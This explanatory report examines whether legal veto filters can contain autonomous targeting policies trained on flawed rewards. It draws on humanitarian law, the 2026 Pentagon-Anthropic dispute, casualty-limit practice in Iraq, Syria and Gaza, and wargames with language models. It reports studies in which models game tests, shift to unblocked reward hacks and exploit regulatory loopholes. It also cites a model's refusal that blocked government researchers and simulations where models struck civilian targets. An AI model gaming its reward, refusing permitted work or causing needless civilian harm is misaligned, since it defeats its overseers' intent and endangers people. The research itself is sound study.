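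Karwowski and colleagues explain the decline with geometry. They represent each policy as a point that records how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat sides, and a reward is a direction in that space. Training on the flawed reward moves the point in that reward's direction until it reaches a side, then along the side. If the angle between the flawed reward and the true one is less than 90 degrees, both rewards rise at first, but the true reward may fall once the point starts moving along the side.

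The experiments had no filter, but the same geometry suggests how one would affect the choice. Forbidding actions confines the point to one part of the solid, so the angle between the reward and the intended objective has to be measured within that part. A reward can be close to the intended objective across all actions but far from it across the permitted ones. Testing a reward without the filter could therefore mislead evaluators about how the two will work together.

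Some of the theory favors filters. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the result of strong optimization depends on how extreme a measure's errors can get relative to the real gains. If huge errors are relatively likely, stronger optimization eventually selects for them and does harm. In the five-option example, the error is H, the harm that the reward omits. A filter that caps H removes the largest errors, so the policy picks B instead of something like A.

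### Specification gaming in recent systems

Most of the recent evidence on specification gaming comes from language models. It concerns text and computer code, so it can show that the mechanism is real but not how often a weapon would behave this way.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates two overlapping causes of the problem. The reward itself may be wrong, which is usually fixed by changing it, or the reward may be reasonable but the environment has a bug or a missing rule, which is usually fixed by adding a constraint. A veto filter is a constraint, so using one to deal with a misspecified reward applies a remedy meant for a faulty environment.

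Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) came close to testing this directly in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a model to write programs and rewarded it for passing tests that it could trick in three ways. One trick was to return an object that evaluates as equal to any correct answer. When about 40% of the model's solutions were hacks, they copied the model and continued training each copy with two of the three tricks blocked.

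The copies moved to whichever trick remained. After 60 more training steps, that trick accounted for 85% to 91% of the hacks in each copy and appeared in 49% to 61% of all solutions. Blocking two tricks had not brought hacking below its earlier level. Another copy was rewarded using a complete set of tests, and its hacking rate dropped from 40% to 3%. When the researchers restored the flawed reward, frequent hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

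In these copies, the model kept learning after the block, so the result supports the claim that training under a partial filter redirects a policy, but it does not show what a policy with fixed parameters would do.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated settings, such as airline ticketing and drug patents, in which a model wrote plans to score well under a set of written regulations. Whenever the model found a loophole, the system added a new rule to close it, and any later plan that broke one of these added rules earned zero.

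For 32 of the settings, the researchers took real regulations and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but its plans used ones that matched about 61% of the removed amendments. In longer runs, later plans often kept the same trick while fitting the wording of the new patches more closely. Making the scoring penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model found.

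This is good evidence that reward pressure can produce plans that obey the rules but defeat their purpose. It is weaker evidence about how well such plans would work in reality, because a language model both simulated the consequences and judged which loopholes matched. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares the general problem to drafting laws for people who have an interest in satisfying the letter of the law but not its spirit.

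In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models eight tasks that allowed them to score well in an unintended way. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every frontier model tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the tasks. Telling a model not to exploit particular features of a task substantially reduced this behavior but did not eliminate it.

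They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gaming rates were 32% to 170% higher after training, with the largest increases in coding tasks. Some of the earlier models lacked the skill for the more complicated exploits, which may explain part of the difference.

Rates also vary widely between tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites tests by the research organization METR in which frontier models gamed 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks but more than 30% on research engineering tasks. No single percentage could be a reasonable estimate for a targeting policy.

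### When the choice does not drift

A misspecified reward does no damage if it ranks the permitted options well. It could be badly wrong about attack A and still be safe to use with the filter, as long as it ranks C above B. The reward therefore only has to rank the best permitted options correctly.

That demand is easier to meet when the policy has few options. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Joar Skalse and colleagues about "unhackable" rewards. A stated reward is unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. When the set of policies is large enough, a stated reward is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, unless it gives every policy the same value. When the set is finite, an imperfect but unhackable reward always exists under a mild condition. The theorem doesn't include a method for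 finding that reward, but with five options designers can check the ranking by hand.

The drift also disappears if the filter removes every bad option. In the example, a filter that compared attacks might refuse B because C offers almost the same advantage with far less harm. Thorough blocking can work well in practice. According to *Every Model Cheats*, making the environment harder to exploit cut the number of exploits by 87.7% in the Reward Hacking Benchmark, a set of tasks in which models use software tools. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, by contrast, blocking two of three tricks mostly shifted the model to the third, which suggests that it matters a great deal how many of the exploits are blocked.

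However, stricter rules can also block good actions. A filter that permitted no civilian harm at all would block C, the best option, along with the bad one. The policy would be left with D, whose intended value of 3 is higher than B's but only half of C's.

A policy that optimizes weakly may never reach the options where the reward diverges from the intended objective. Choosing at random among the four permitted options gives an average harm of 2.75, compared with 9 for the policy that maximizes its reward. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, training on a reward that contains very little information about people's preferences can still improve on an untrained system if designers limit optimization by the right amount.

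An armed system does not fit the argument's starting assumption that an untrained system is useless but harmless, like a robot that falls over and stays there. Random choice looks good in the example only because the filter has already refused A and two of the four remaining options harm nobody. A weapon that chose carelessly among real attacks could kill civilians through incompetence, so weakening its policy would replace some of the risk from a wrong objective with a risk of ordinary error.

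## Harm that a legal filter lets through

A veto filter can allow an attack that the law forbids, because its checks cover less than the law requires. It can also allow an attack that is lawful but does harm the commander could easily have avoided. Lawyers and programmers can add missing legal checks, but even a complete set would not block a lawful attack.

### Duties that compare one attack with another

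The most detailed rules are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I. Article 51 sets out the rules of distinction and proportionality, including a ban on attacks that strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. The proportionality rule requires attackers to weigh civilian harm against the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

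Article 57 sets out the precautions. These duties apply throughout an operation and require more care as the risk to civilians rises, according to CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Estonia. Most of them depend on facts that go beyond a single proposed attack.

| Provision | What the attacker must do | What a filter would need to know |
|---|---|---|
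| Article 51(5)(b) | Refrain from an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm | The harm and advantage of this attack |
| Article 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify the target | Which further checks were possible |
| Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | Choose means and methods that avoid, or at least minimize, civilian harm | The other weapons, times and methods available |
| Article 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful | What happens after the approval |
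| Article 57(2)(c) | Warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit | Whether a warning was possible |
| Article 57(3) | Among targets offering a similar advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least | The other targets |

Suppose a commander wants to stop trains on a railway for 48 hours. Striking a junction inside a town would achieve this, but would be expected to kill six civilians. Striking the same line in open country would also achieve it, and would be expected to kill none. Even if six deaths are not excessive for that advantage, Article 57(3) rules out striking the junction. But if the army cannot reach the open stretch, striking the junction may be lawful, even though the expected harm and the advantage are the same.

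A filter that looks only at the proposed attack must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Its proportionality test uses two numbers, the expected harm H(a) and the military advantage M(a) of attack a. The duty to choose among targets has a different form:

permit a only if no available attack b has M(b) ≈ M(a) and H(b) < H(a).

To apply it, the filter needs a list of the other attacks and an estimate of harm and advantage for each.

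The designs described earlier do some of this. Arkin's governor compares weapons and release positions for a single target, which covers part of the duty to choose means, but it does not search for other targets. The model by Zurek and colleagues compares whole attacks, but only those its first component lists. If a learned policy supplies that list, its training influences which alternatives reach the legal test. A policy with a misspecified objective might omit the open stretch of track, and the junction would then pass the test as the least harmful option listed.

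The wording also leaves room for argument. Article 57(3) applies only "when a choice is possible", and states generally read "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. A planner with ten minutes can fairly say there was no time to examine 50 alternatives. That claim is harder to make when software can compare thousands of attacks in a second, so automation may increase what the law requires of its users. Article 57 does not explicitly require a person to make the comparison, and some military lawyers argue that a machine could do it as well or better.

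### Which states the duties bind

By April 2010, 169 states had agreed to be bound by Additional Protocol I, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). A few more have joined since. Russia, Ukraine, China, France and the United Kingdom are parties. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India, Iran and Türkiye are not parties. The Protocol therefore did not apply as a treaty to the US strikes on Iran in 2026.

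States that have not joined the treaty still have duties under customary law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. Rules on the conduct of hostilities exist in both the Protocol and custom, according to the ICRC's online casebook, and the customary rules also cover civil wars. Diakonia, a Swedish organization that teaches humanitarian law, traces the general duty of precaution to Rule 15 of the ICRC's study of customary law. The study covers the choice of means in Rule 17 and the choice among targets in Rule 21.

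The study is influential, but states do not have to accept its findings. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, but US Army lawyers took the position during the 1991 Gulf War that Article 57(3) was not customary law, and that an attacker could weigh it against the mission and the risk to its own forces. A US filter could therefore omit the comparison of targets, and government lawyers could argue for the omission. British lawyers could not make the same argument, because the treaty binds the United Kingdom.

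### Lawful attacks that do avoidable harm

An attack can kill many people and still pass the filter if the target is important enough, because the word "excessive" doesn't set a maximum number of deaths. Nor does it mean "more than necessary".

The comparative duties close only part of this gap. Suppose the strike in open country would stop the trains for 36 hours instead of 48. A commander could argue that the advantage is no longer similar and strike the junction. Many people would give up 12 hours of delay to save six lives, but Article 57(3) would not clearly require it. A policy rewarded for hours of delay would strike the junction whenever the filter allowed it, just as the policy in the five-option example picked B over C.

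Objects that serve both an army and a town are especially difficult, and the law has no separate category for them. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. A power station that supplies a radar site and 50,000 homes can meet that definition. Lawyers disagree about what counts as civilian harm when such a station is attacked. Some would count only injuries to people and damage to other civilian property, because the station is a military objective. Others would also count the loss of electricity to the homes.

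A programmer has to pick one of these answers. If the filter's database labels each object as either civilian or military, changing the station's label from civilian to military can remove 50,000 homes from the proportionality calculation without anyone deciding to exclude them.

Article 54 gives drinking water installations extra protection by banning attacks on them for the specific purpose of denying civilians the water. But in the bridge example, the policy destroys the pipe because the vehicles on the bridge earn points, not to deprive the town of water. The damage to the pipe would therefore mainly fall under the proportionality test, whose result depends on how much of the later harm the filter counts.

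Harm that a legal filter lets through can take weeks to appear. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition air strikes cut off most of Iraq's electricity. Water treatment and sewage plants lost power, and waterborne disease spread in the following months. Sanctions and fighting inside Iraq also contributed, so it is hard to say how many deaths the strikes caused. The 2016 edition of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* tells commanders to count deaths expected very soon after an attack on a power plant, for example in a hospital that loses electricity, but does not require them to count remote harms. Other lawyers would include any indirect harm that a commander could reasonably foresee.

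Penalizing civilian harm in the reward may not solve the problem of delay, because training usually discounts later rewards. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, harm that appears 200 steps after an attack has a weight of 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. At that weight, 100 deaths that late from contaminated water would count about as much as 13 immediate deaths.

Harm can also build up across attacks that are each lawful. Suppose a town has ten electrical substations and needs six of them to keep its water pumps running. A filter that compares each strike with the undamaged network would find no effect on the water supply, even for the fifth strike, which stops the pumps. A filter that updated its map after every strike could catch the fifth, but the first four would already have used up the town's reserve, so a single breakdown would stop the pumps.

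The law generally tests proportionality attack by attack, so strikes that each pass can together kill many civilians. If each of 1,000 strikes carried an expected 0.5 civilian deaths, every strike might pass, but the expected total would be 500. Several NATO members declared when they ratified the Protocol that they would assess the advantage from an attack "considered as a whole". That is reasonable if planners also add up the harm. A filter will approve too many strikes if it credits each one with its contribution to a large operation but counts only that strike's own casualties.

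### A hypothetical preference for infrastructure

In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) describe a hypothetical weapon that keeps learning during a war. It learns to favor logistics and infrastructure targets that it rates as important to the enemy. Over time it starts attacking civilian bridges and power plants, causing widespread destruction and a humanitarian crisis. Colijn and Podar did not build or simulate such a system, specify its reward, or include a legal veto filter.

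With a filter, the outcome would depend on how the infrastructure was used. A strike on a bridge that only civilians used would fail the test of distinction, provided that the database was correct. But armies also use bridges and electricity, so many of these targets could count as military objectives. The filter would then have to rely on the proportionality test, which is subject to disagreements about indirect harm. It might block strikes on plainly civilian targets but still allow a long series of lawful strikes on the infrastructure that the army and the town shared.

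A filter would work better in another of their scenarios, where a system tasked with reducing the sound of gunfire starts attacking construction sites and fireworks. Its objective is at least as flawed, but the targets are civilian, so a filter with accurate information would reject them.

### Orders stricter than the law

Defenders of the existing law can reply that its flexibility is deliberate. The states that wrote the Protocol used words such as "feasible" and "excessive" because commanders act on incomplete information in circumstances no treaty could list. A fixed limit on civilian deaths would also give an enemy a reason to place its forces among civilians. A government that wants to do less harm than the law permits can give its own forces stricter orders, and engineers can add those orders to a filter's legal rules.

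This is a good but incomplete reply. If the law permits up to six expected deaths for a certain target and a commander's order permits two, the filter can enforce the limit of two. But it can enforce only orders that someone thought to write, and a later government can withdraw them without changing any treaty.

US policy shows how quickly that can happen. In August 2022, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. It issued a binding instruction in December 2023. By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven of the objectives, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026). That month, senior officials proposed major changes to the program. As of April 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision, but the steering committee had stopped meeting and many of the staff had left or moved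 to other work.

Congress requires the Pentagon to run a center for civilian protection. The center shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of September, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.) The report describes the cut as approximately two thirds, but by its own figures it was more than three quarters.

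The cuts also ended a shared data platform for records of civilian harm. That loss matters because someone has to combine the records of many attacks to notice harm that builds up over a campaign. Before the cuts, the center had developed a map layer of civilian surroundings for Maven and an AI assistant for military staff. In one exercise, the assistant reduced the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97%, but the report gives no comparable result for accuracy.

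In the spring of 2026, the policy was still formally in place, but much of the organization that supported it was gone. The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon might no longer comply with its own instruction, which federal law requires it to have. Officials at the Joint Staff and the combatant commands said the cuts increased risks to US personnel and missions. The Pentagon's policy office said it was reviewing the center and the policy, but it did not agree that it needed a new plan to ensure compliance with the law.

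Supporters of the cuts see the program as a restriction the law never imposed. The Federalist Society commentary *Refocus Civilian Harm Mitigation on Fighting Enemy War Crimes* calls for abolishing the plan and the instruction, and blames civilian harm on unlawful conduct by America's enemies. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026), in *From Promise to Peril*, argue that the reversal has contributed to more civilian casualties. The timing fits their argument, but the United States also began a large war in the same period, so the effect of the cuts is hard to isolate.

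Withdrawing an order could affect a learned policy faster than a human staff. Officers who have worked under a limit of two deaths may remain cautious for a while after the limit rises to six. A policy that maximizes its reward will not carry over this caution unless it was trained to. If attacks with more expected deaths score higher, the policy will select them as soon as engineers change the filter, without retraining.

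### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, fought over whether a supplier could set limits stricter than the law. The dispute concerned general-purpose language models, which are very different from a trained targeting policy.

On January 9, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy signed by Hegseth. In it, the department ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to every AI services contract within 180 days, and to use models without "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The department also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

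Anthropic already allowed military customers to use Claude for work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It agreed to remove most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which quotes the correspondence between the two sides.

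In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for the two restrictions (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but argued that current models were not reliable enough to power them and that the necessary guardrails did not exist. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

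Only the surveillance argument is mainly about conduct that is lawful but harmful. An unreliable weapon might well make unlawful attacks, so a defender of "any lawful use" could answer that commanders already have a legal duty not to use it that way. That answer depends on commanders being able to tell when a model is too unreliable. Anthropic held that the developer had relevant knowledge of how its models fail.

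The Pentagon mainly argued that suppliers should not decide how the military uses their models. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Three days later, he wrote that the military must have access to the models for "every LAWFUL purpose" and that the commander-in-chief and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine its fate.

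Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, added an operational argument in a memo of March 2. He wrote that Anthropic wanted terms that would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law", and that the company might disable or alter the model during a military operation. He later said that in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the restrictions. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, similarly argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

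The democratic argument is a serious one, because voters can remove a government but not a company's management, and phoning a supplier in the middle of a battle is a poor procedure. The argument is weaker against a supplier that states its limits in advance and is willing to lose the contract. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on February 27, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing that "we are very close here".

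On August 27, the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. It set aside the designation under one of the statutes, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The court also found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The company therefore had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions in its contract.

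The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the designation under the other statute. That law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation even with good intentions, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". The dissenting judge thought this statute also required malicious intent.

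Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. The California order describes a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the commercial model instead of the government version. The incident shows that trained restrictions can block legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence of how the military version would behave.

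These rulings concerned procurement powers and constitutional rights. They did not settle whether lawfulness should be the only limit on military AI.

The Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full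 court would probably agree to hear the case.

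## Evidence from military casualty limits and simulated wars

Reporters have documented how some military staffs behaved under numerical limits on civilian deaths. This is indirect evidence about whether a learned policy drifts toward its filter's limit, since direct evidence would have to come from an armed policy.

These cases are analogies, because people and institutions made the choices. An officer may hold back out of conscience or fear of a court-martial, and a learned policy has neither unless its reward supplies a substitute. If people drift toward the limit of what the rules allow despite these reasons for restraint, it is more plausible that a policy would too, but finding that people don't drift would be little reassurance about a policy.

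### Iraq, 2003: a signature above 30

Before the invasion of Iraq, US planners estimated how many civilians each planned airstrike would kill. If the estimate was above 30, the strike could still go ahead, but only if Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld or President George W. Bush personally approved it. Marc Garlasco, then the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, called 30 the "magic number" in Salon's *When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?* (2007).

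Planners therefore had a reason to get their estimates down to 30 or less, since a strike sent to Washington could be delayed or refused. According to Garlasco, about 300 targets were above the threshold in January 2003. The Air Force changed the angles, fuzes and sizes of the bombs, which left about 25 targets above it. Washington approved all of those except two buildings that housed foreign journalists. Almost all of the threshold's effect came from redesigned attacks rather than refusals.

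A senior Central Command official gave Human Rights Watch a similar figure of 24 to 28 high-damage targets, of which US forces struck 20. Garlasco later worked for Human Rights Watch, but this figure came from someone else, which makes his account more credible.

More than 90% of the targets above the line thus dropped below it. Planners may have been avoiding the need for a signature, but the drop fits just as well with an effort to spare civilians, because the duty of precautions requires this kind of adjustment. The final casualty estimates would help distinguish the two motives. Suppose a strike starts at 45 expected deaths, and a smaller bomb and a better angle could reduce that to 5. A staff that only wanted to avoid the signature could stop at 30, while one that wanted to minimize harm would continue to 5. Garlasco reported how many targets dropped below the line but not how far.

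A lower casualty estimate may not mean a safer strike. Garlasco told Defense Daily that his team had used historical census figures, and he asked how the military could know its models were any good if nobody checked them against the actual deaths. The US military dropped its casualty cutoff from official doctrine in 2018.

Human Rights Watch found that the estimates generally worked well for strikes planned in advance. The worst results came from 50 hurried strikes on Iraqi leaders. None killed its intended target, and four that the organization investigated killed 42 civilians. A numerical threshold can restrain a strike only if someone estimates the casualties, but a Defense Department source said that Central Command had not made adequate estimates for all of these strikes because it believed there was no time.

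### Syria: Talon Anvil and the self-defense category

Emergency air support had the same weakness. Colonel Gary Crowder, who helped run the air wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, told Salon in 2007 that most civilian deaths occurred when troops under fire called for bombs, because nobody had time for a formal estimate. In Syria, a US unit carried out most of its strikes under the rules for such emergencies.

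The unit was Task Force 9, a secret special operations force, and Talon Anvil was the cell that directed its strikes against the Islamic State. A planned strike had to pass review by analysts and lawyers, sometimes after weeks of drone surveillance. Soldiers had an incentive to declare a strike self-defense because they could then skip much of that process and strike sooner. The rules allowed this when an enemy attacked or showed "hostile intent" toward US troops or their local allies.

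The New York Times' *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021) reports that by late 2018 the task force was claiming self-defense for about 80% of the airstrikes it called in, although its soldiers were usually well behind the front lines. According to Stars and Stripes' summary of a second Times investigation (2021), Talon Anvil improperly claimed self-defense on numerous missions, even when the targets were far from the fighting. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser, told the Times that the civilian casualty rate in Syria rose significantly in each year Talon Anvil operated and was ten times that of similar operations in Afghanistan.

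The best-documented case is a strike near the town of Baghuz on March 18, 2019. The task force called in a 500-pound bomb on a place where women and children were sheltering, and then two 2,000-pound bombs on the people who fled. The task force logged the strike as self-defense. Video from a high-definition drone showed two or three armed men who did not appear to be fighting. The task force was watching through a poorer camera and, according to Central Command, did not know the better drone was there.

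An initial assessment counted about 70 dead. Central Command later acknowledged 80 deaths but said the strike was justified. It counted 16 of the dead as fighters and four as civilians, and said it was unclear whether the other 60 were civilians. Human Rights Watch (2022) criticized the Pentagon's subsequent review, partly for its elastic definition of a combatant.

An Air Force lawyer reported the strike as a possible war crime. He also raised concerns that the unit had added details to the log to support the self-defense label. If he was right, an auditor who relied on the log would have concluded that the strike was correctly classified.

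Some of the alleged harm may have been lawful. CIA officers complained that in about ten incidents the task force hit targets knowing civilians would die. The Pentagon's inspector general investigated, and a former task force officer said the secret report found all of those strikes legal.

Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force master sergeant who directed airstrikes, rejects the idea that the unit abused its rules. In the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022), he points out that enemy gun trucks closing in on friendly troops, or artillery within range of them, are a threat even from miles away, and that the rules set no maximum distance. He also cites a 2018 military review that found that delegating approval to lower commanders did not directly increase civilian casualties.

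His point about distance is good. Local allies needed air support whether or not Americans were near the front, so heavy ground fighting could explain part of the 80%. It could also explain part of the rising casualty rate, since by the end the remaining fighters were trapped in a small area with their families. The review supports him less, because it assessed strikes from 2015 to 2017, before the period the 80% figure describes. It also dealt with who approved strikes, whereas the main allegation is that the unit mislabeled them.

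### Gaza: limits that commanders moved

On October 7, 2023, hours after the start of a Hamas-led attack that killed up to 1,200 people in southern Israel, the Israeli military gave mid-ranking officers the authority to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. The same order allowed officers to target the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt, and the limit had rarely reached 10. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports these changes based on interviews by New York Times reporters with more than 100 soldiers and officials.

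Officers were also under pressure to find targets. Five told the Times that the military encouraged many of them to propose a certain number each day. An officer identified as B. recalled in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) that superiors shouted at his team to bring more targets.

When the rules stopped requiring roof warnings, Israeli officers mostly stopped accepting the risk that a warning would let the target escape. In 2014, before bombing the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, officers phoned his neighbors and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof. Everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. After October 7, an order made roof warnings optional, and officers said they then rarely used them. There was no warning on October 10, when a one-ton bomb hit the house al-Najjar was visiting and killed him and 20 of his relatives, according to his brother.

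The choice of bombs is an even closer parallel to a policy under a filter. Three intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the army used only unguided bombs on suspected junior militants, to save the expensive precise ones. One of them said the only remaining question was whether an attack on the building was allowed, given the expected civilian deaths. In effect, the cost of the bomb determined the method, and civilian harm counted only as a limit. The policy in the five-option example came to prefer B to C in the same way.

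Many of the junior suspects came from Lavender, a program that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Lavender did not choose attacks. Officers set the score above which a person became a target, and on days when they ran short of targets, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. Officers had checked a sample of several hundred and found it right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for everyone it marked, about 3,700 of them were not militants, and lowering the threshold would probably have made it less accurate. A minimum certainty like the one in Arkin's governor protects civilians much less if the people who need more targets can lower it.

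The casualty limit also changed. B. said that it was 15 per junior militant in the first week, then dropped to five, which made attacks "really difficult" because officers could no longer bomb a house when the whole family was home. Commanders later raised it again, he said. The Times, however, reports that the limit was 20 from the first day and fell to 10 on November 5 for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat, and that by late January nearly all such deadly strikes needed special permission. In both reports, the limits were far looser than before the war.

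Another order, on October 8, allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Officials described this as a cap on the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota they had to reach. The military removed the cap two days later, which left little time to see whether officers treated it that way.

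The Israeli military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed after October 7 but said that its forces had consistently followed the law. It called the conflict unprecedented and pointed to Hamas's tunnels and practice of hiding among civilians. It told +972 Magazine that an analyst must independently examine every target and that officers weigh the expected advantage and harm of each attack individually.

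A casualty threshold should be only one step in that process. JINSA, a US policy institute, explains that an attack within the threshold still needs a proportionality assessment. One of the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said that the principle of proportionality did not exist in practice. His testimony is anonymous, whereas the Times confirmed the content of the orders with officers who were familiar with them.

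It is also possible that the officers were doing what their commanders wanted. Israel's leaders believed the country faced an existential threat and deliberately accepted a greater risk to civilians, and some sources described a wish for revenge. If so, the officers' objective was not misspecified from the commanders' point of view, however much harm it did. The case is better evidence of how much behavior can change when a limit is loosened than of people pursuing a goal nobody intended.

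The monitoring group Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere. Israel had raised the limit, widened the list of targets and sped up the bombing all at once, so we cannot separate the effect of the higher limit from the effects of the other changes.

The deaths also don't show how close planners thought they were to the limit, because their estimates of how many people were in a building could be far too low. Officers often assumed that a building's residents had fled at the same rate as those in the surrounding area, which they judged from phone use. On November 16, a strike hit a house on the edge of Gaza City where 52 people were staying, but this method would have given an estimate of only a handful. At least 42 people died, by the surviving brothers' count.

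### Language models in simulated wars

Unlike real wars, simulations can record every choice and keep the rules constant. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulations of an air conflict with three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. In each run, six copies of one model played six unnamed nations for 14 turns. Each nation could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, de-escalation and 15 kinds of strike. Each model played ten runs set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

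Five of the possible strikes were on military targets, five on dual-use targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, and five on civilian targets. Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian target a casualty value by averaging the civilian casualties in three real attacks. The dual-use values ranged from 5 for a bridge to 30 for a railway station, and the civilian values from 64 for an airport to 221 for a residential city.

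| Model | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run | Mean casualty value, turns 1–4 | Mean casualty value, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

A veto filter with correct information would have blocked the strikes on civilian targets. Strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful, so they are more relevant to permitted harm. They outnumbered civilian strikes by about 5 to 1 for LLaMA and 16 to 1 for Gemini.

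The models also differed much less in their strikes on dual-use targets than in their strikes on civilian ones. LLaMA attacked civilian targets almost four times as often as Gemini but dual-use targets only 18% more often, and Drinkall found no statistically significant difference between the models in dual-use strikes. A buyer who chose the model with the fewest plainly unlawful strikes would have gained little protection against dual-use strikes, which a filter might allow.

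Changing only the region sometimes changed the models' choices. Gemini chose 82% more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and LLaMA chose 48% more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. With ten runs per region, the size of these differences is uncertain.

Across all three models, the mean casualty value rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. This mean combines dual-use and civilian strikes, so a few more civilian strikes can raise it even if dual-use strikes become no more harmful. For example, if a model made 20 strikes worth 14 each and replaced one with a strike on a hospital, worth 210, the mean would rise to 23.8. Civilian strikes did become more frequent in later turns, so a filter would have removed some of the increase. Only a separate mean for dual-use strikes could show whether potentially lawful attacks also became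 more harmful.

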